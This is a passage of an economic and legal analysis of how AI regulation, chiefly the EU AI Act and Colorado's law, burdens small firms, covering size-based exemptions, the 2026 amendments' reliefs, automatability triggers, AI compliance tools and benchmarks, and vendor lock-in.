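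The computing power a company uses to train a model is a rough guide to its wealth. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, put the cost of 10^26 FLOP at about $100 million in 2023. But computing keeps getting cheaper. If the price halved every two and a half years, the same training run would cost $25 million in 2028, and one at the EU's limit would cost $2.5 million, which many start-ups could afford. O'Keefe and Frazier add that newer reasoning models have weakened the link between training compute and ability, so some proposals would measure a company's total spending on AI instead.

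A revenue threshold still works as computing gets cheaper. It also exempts young companies that have raised billions but sold little, and these may be the most likely to challenge the leaders. This leaves a gap in safety coverage, because a model that can help someone build a weapon is just as dangerous when its developer has few customers.

### What an exemption is worth

In the earlier model of entry, a tenth firm would enter once the market reached €121 million without the law, or €189 million with it. Exempting newcomers lowers the threshold back to €121 million while the nine incumbents still pay. But if the tenth firm sees an even chance of outgrowing the exemption and having to pay the €0.5625 million, it will wait until the market reaches €155 million. An exemption therefore protects competition best if its limit is well above the size at which a firm starts to threaten incumbents.

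Exempt firms may also have to pay for advice, because a company that knows its own revenue may still not know whether the law covers its product. Colorado's new law excludes 14 kinds of technology, from firewalls to spell-checkers, and lists nine kinds of decision that do not count. It excludes a tool that only summarises applications for a person to read, but covers one that ranks applicants if the ranking affects who gets hired. Alston & Bird describe "a complex web of cross-referencing and overlapping definitions" whose scope new rules or lawsuits may have to settle. But some exclusions are cheap to use. The maker of a general chatbot stays outside the law if it doesn't market the product for such decisions and its usage policy forbids them.

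Contracts can impose duties on firms that a size threshold would have exempted. Under the AI Act, a company that supplies a model or component for a high-risk system must sign a written agreement with the system's provider, setting out the information and technical help it will give. The Act does not exempt small suppliers, though it does exempt those that release tools other than general-purpose models under an open-source licence. The European Union's 2026 amendments introduced fines for breaching the duty to sign an agreement. A small supplier might avoid selling to providers of high-risk systems as a result. But a start-up that builds a hiring tool on a large company's model benefits from the same rule, because the model maker must give it information and technical help.

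Colorado's new law voids any contract clause that makes one party pay for the other's unlawful discrimination. Without that rule, a bank could require a ten-person supplier to cover the bank's liability for discrimination, and the supplier's small size would not protect it.

### Staying small

Firms may also avoid growing past a size threshold. The best evidence comes from France, where labour law adds duties, including a works council, when a firm reaches 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found unusually many firms just below 50 employees. It estimated that the duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour and cost the economy 3.4 per cent of GDP, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely. Small firms gained overall, and workers lost the most.

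Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen studied the same limit in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*. The share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees, and firms of that size respond less when demand for their products grows. They estimated that the rules reduce total French innovation by about 5 per cent, mostly by discouraging minor improvements.

The French results probably overstate the effect that AI laws would have, because the cost of the French duties grows with the workforce, while most costs under the AI Act are fixed. Suppose a firm earns €5,000 a year per employee, and a law costs it a fixed €20,000 a year once it has 50 employees. It earns €245,000 with 49 employees, €230,000 with 50, and €245,000 again with 53. Only a firm that expected to stop growing at about that size would stay below 50 to avoid the law.

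The incentive to stay below the threshold is even weaker for frontier developers. If crossing a $500 million revenue threshold adds $10 million a year in compliance costs, and the company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar, it needs another $50 million in annual revenue to cover them. A company whose revenue doubles every year would grow by that much in about seven weeks.

Slow-growing application developers are more likely to be harmed. Trebbi and Zhang find that firms with around 500 employees spend the largest share of their payroll on compliance, which suggests that an exemption limit set too low would help the firms that threaten incumbents least. EU legislators gave a similar reason when they extended the AI Act's reliefs to larger firms, saying that firms just above the old limit tend to grow faster and innovate more than smaller ones.

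### Relief inside the AI Act

The AI Act lightens but does not remove the duties of small firms that sell high-risk systems. The original reliefs went mostly to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which have fewer than 250 employees and either turnover of up to €50 million or total assets of up to €43 million. The 2026 amendments extended several of these reliefs to "small mid-caps", which the Council of the EU describes as firms with fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of up to €150 million or total assets of up to €129 million. The European Parliament's *Simplified rules for small “mid-cap” companies* (2026) describes the new category as a way to avoid "cliff-edge situations", in which a growing firm's obligations suddenly multiply.

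| Relief | Who had it before July 2026 | Who has it now |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified technical documentation | SMEs | SMEs and small mid-caps |
| Simplified quality management system | Firms with fewer than ten employees | SMEs without partner or linked companies |
| Lower maximum fines | SMEs | SMEs; small mid-caps, except for banned practices |
| Priority access to regulatory sandboxes | SMEs | SMEs; small mid-caps in the EU-level sandbox |
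| Lower fees for outside assessment | SMEs | SMEs |

The cap on fines is the clearest gain. For most breaches the maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications of language models. Large firms face whichever is higher, and small ones whichever is lower. A start-up with €2 million in turnover therefore risks €60,000 instead of €15 million. The maximum fine still jumps when a firm outgrows the category, but this happens at a higher turnover. A firm at the €150 million turnover limit risks at most €4.5 million, and one that outgrows the category risks €15 million.

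Simplified documentation will save little. The Commission's 2021 study put documentation and records at €4,390 a year, much less than the cost of setting up a quality management system. The relief for quality management could save much more, but it covers only "certain elements", which the Commission has yet to specify. A firm loses this relief if it has a partner or linked company, which broadly means one that owns at least a quarter of it, with some exceptions for venture capital. A start-up could therefore lose the relief by selling a large stake to an established technology company.

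Lower assessment fees matter little to sellers of hiring software, because most of them can assess their own products. They matter more to makers of medical devices.

In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops and tests a product under an authority's supervision before selling it. Each EU country must have one running, alone or jointly, by 2 August 2027, only four months before the high-risk duties reach hiring software. The amendments also allow the EU's AI Office to open its own. In *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026), ACT, the App Association, welcomes this EU-level sandbox as a way for start-ups to reduce their risks but warns that the entry rules remain vague.

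Small firms have priority access to the EU-level sandbox, but few start-ups are likely to qualify. It covers only systems that the AI Office supervises, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those embedded in the largest online platforms and search engines. A start-up that builds on another company's model would normally have to apply to a national sandbox instead.

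ACT also says that the rules on general-purpose models gained no comparable relief for small firms, and that too few approved bodies exist to assess the expected number of high-risk products. It adds that small firms had asked for templates and practical tools but mostly received changes to the legal text.

### Longer laws with lighter duties

Each relief adds text to the law. The amending regulation, whose stated aim is simplification, takes up 41 pages of the European Union's Official Journal. Much of that concerns other matters, such as the AI Office's powers and the ban on systems that generate sexual images without consent. But the reliefs also give firms more to read. A mid-sized firm that wants to know its maximum fine has to read the article on penalties, then a new definition, then a separate Commission recommendation that the definition refers to. Colliard and Georg suspected that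 small banks face a similar burden.

Longer text can still save a firm money. The duty to support AI literacy used to be a single paragraph requiring firms to ensure, as far as they could, that staff knew enough about AI. It now has three paragraphs, and under one of them firms need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The new version is more complex by word count, but a ten-person firm has less to fear from it and less reason to hire a lawyer.

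A flat exemption is quicker to read than a graded set of reliefs. If the Act did not apply to sellers of hiring software with under €2 million in turnover, most of them could stop reading after one sentence. But the exemption would harm applicants rejected by a biased tool, and a small seller's product can still screen thousands of people.

### Rules that wait for automation

O'Keefe and Frazier usually take opposite sides on AI regulation, but they agree that AI will do much of the compliance work. It could test models for weaknesses, compile transparency reports, watch for incidents and follow changes in the law. They propose that legislatures add "automatability triggers" to some laws, so that a rule takes effect only once AI can do most of that work cheaply.

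Their example is a law that would fine anyone who exports certain AI models without permission. It would cover models that cost more than $10 million in computing to train and make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. Human experts do much of the testing for that ability, which a large developer can afford more easily than a small one. Under the trigger, the law would start one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found an automated system that:

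- can tell whether the law covers a given model;
- wrongly flags at most 1 per cent of the models outside the law and misses at most 1 per cent of those inside it;
- is available to every regulated firm on fair terms, for no more than $10,000 per test;
- produces a readable summary for people to check.

A size threshold does not reduce the cost of complying with a rule, but it applies the rule only to firms that can afford it. A trigger limits the cost for every firm. If the test cost $10,000, that would be 0.1 per cent of the computing budget of the smallest developer covered.

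Even with these low error rates, about half of the system's alarms would be false if only 1% of models were dangerous. Out of 1,000 models, it would catch about ten dangerous ones and also flag about ten of the 990 harmless ones. A large developer could pay experts to contest a false alarm, but a small one might have to give up the release.

Triggers can also leave the public unprotected for a time because, as O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge, a dangerous ability may arrive before the tool that detects it. Firms could not know years ahead when the law would start, and would then have a month's notice. That kind of uncertainty makes investors wait. Developers that dislike a rule would also have a reason not to build the tool that activates it, although other companies could profit from building one.

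Some burdens would remain even with automated compliance. If a law makes developers wait six months before releasing a model's weights, no software can shorten the wait. O'Keefe and Frazier also doubt that AI can replace tests that require people to try to make a model misbehave.

In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Ohm (2025), a law professor at Georgetown University, argues that AI will drive the cost of compliance work close to zero and that cheap AI-based consultancies will bring the savings to small firms. His main example is the AI Act, which mostly requires summarising, documenting and assessing. He leaves out the cost of changing the product, such as redesigning a hiring tool so that a person can overrule it. He also warns that cheap compliance could tempt legislators to write laws too complicated for people to understand.

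AI will also reduce the cost of building products, and falling compliance costs reduce the law's effect on entry only if they fall faster than the other costs of starting a business. In the entry model's earlier example, a start-up had a €1 million product and a €600,000 compliance bill, which left room for seven firms instead of nine. If AI cut the product cost to €200,000 and the compliance bill to €300,000, the market would have room for 13 firms, so competition would improve. But it would have room for 21 without the law, so the law would keep out eight firms instead of two.

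### How well AI can read the AI Act

Several research projects have tried to automate parts of compliance. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) evaluates a tool that breaks the Act into linked provisions and uses a product's documentation to identify which requirements apply to it. The researchers tried it on two open-source systems and stress that it does not certify products or replace legal experts. The provider remains responsible if the tool misses a requirement.

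*ComplianceAtlas* (2026) describes AI agents that read a company's answers to a questionnaire, identify where it falls short of the Act and rank possible remedies. The agents did much better than simpler methods. They also had to classify each shortfall precisely, because companies with different problems can give similar answers. The test used 41 answers about nine systems, which is too few to say how reliable the agents are. For example, a tool that got 37 of 41 right could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere between 77 and 96 per cent.

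Larger tests cover narrower skills. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) is a public dataset for testing whether a model can classify a system's risk, find the relevant articles and list the resulting obligations. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) tests models that assess compliance with AI regulation. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) uses questions a business might ask. In one, a contractor licenses an AI system, adjusts it with local data and puts it into service under its own brand. A good answer must combine several articles to determine whether the system is high-risk and whether the contractor has become its provider.

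That last benchmark appeared in November 2026, but its answer key uses the law as it stood on 1 May, before the amendments. An assistant could therefore score full marks and still tell a start-up that its high-risk duties began in August 2026, 16 months too early. Whoever maintains a compliance tool has to keep updating it, which is another fixed cost, although a vendor can spread that cost across many customers.

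Compliance tools cannot look up answers to legal questions that remain unsettled. The Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy", and *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) finds that no adopted standard, guideline or court ruling explains what that means. It gives the example of software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, in a group of 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the disease. One system finds 48 of the cancers but wrongly flags 190 healthy people, so it is right for 80.8 per cent of patients. Another finds 40 and wrongly flags 38, so it is right for 95.2 per cent but misses five times as many cancers. A language model can calculate these figures, but it cannot look up which system the law prefers.

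Even where lawyers could agree on an answer, researchers lack a good test of whether AI reaches it by sound reasoning. In *The Measurement Gap in the Automation of EU Law*, Finck (2026) accepts that language models write legal text of at least median quality but argues that no existing benchmark measures doctrinal legal reasoning, the work of interpreting what a rule means. Most tests cover paralegal tasks, such as finding documents.

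Finck has identified a gap in measurement, not evidence that the models reason badly, but the gap still matters for triggers. An official can test whether a tool detects dangerous biological knowledge, because experiments can show whether the knowledge helps someone do harm. To certify that a tool classifies hiring software correctly 99 per cent of the time, the official would need a large set of hard cases with agreed answers. Triggers therefore suit technical rules better than the vague ones that lead small firms to hire lawyers. Drafting the vague rules more clearly would help both the lawyers and the compliance software.

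### Buying compliance from a large vendor

A ten-person start-up will probably buy a compliance system rather than build its own. How much it saves will depend on competition among sellers. If the work costs €300,000 by hand and only one company sells a tool that regulators trust, that company could charge €290,000. Rival sellers would push the price towards the cost of running the tool.

O'Keefe and Frazier see this danger. They suggest that regulators could approve certain tools and presume that firms using them properly are complying. Small firms that cannot afford a legal dispute would value this presumption highly, which would give approved vendors power over prices. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore suggest approving tools only once several vendors offer them. But those vendors may all rent their models from the same few frontier developers, in which case part of what start-ups now pay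 lawyers would go to those incumbents.

Dependence on a vendor can also make compliance less honest. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a customer that has built its work around one AI supplier:

1. Switching suppliers is expensive, so the customer cannot credibly threaten to leave.
2. Evidence of faults is therefore worth less to the customer, which monitors the system less.
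3. Less evidence reaches the regulator, and the supplier faces a smaller risk of penalties.
4. The supplier still produces the documents that customers require, but does less to prevent harm.

In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the system causes harm 60 per cent of the time if the supplier does nothing. The figure falls to 37 per cent when switching is expensive and 27 per cent when it is cheap. Cheap switching combined with strong independent audits brings it to zero. They chose the numbers for illustration, so the ranking of the cases is more informative than the exact percentages.

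A model maker could easily sell compliance services as well as AI. A start-up that built hiring software on its model and documented the software with its compliance tool would be relying on the model maker to report faults in its own model. Switching to a rival's model would then also mean replacing the compliance records, which would make it harder for customers to leave.

Regulators could offer compliance tools themselves. The AI Act already requires the AI Office to prepare a questionnaire, if possible with an automated tool, for deployers that must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights. O'Keefe and Frazier imagine regulators' AI systems answering companies' questions almost instantly, without showing business secrets to human officials. A start-up would get the same answer as a large company at the same price. But it would have to accept the regulator's reading of the law,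 while the large company could afford to challenge it in court.
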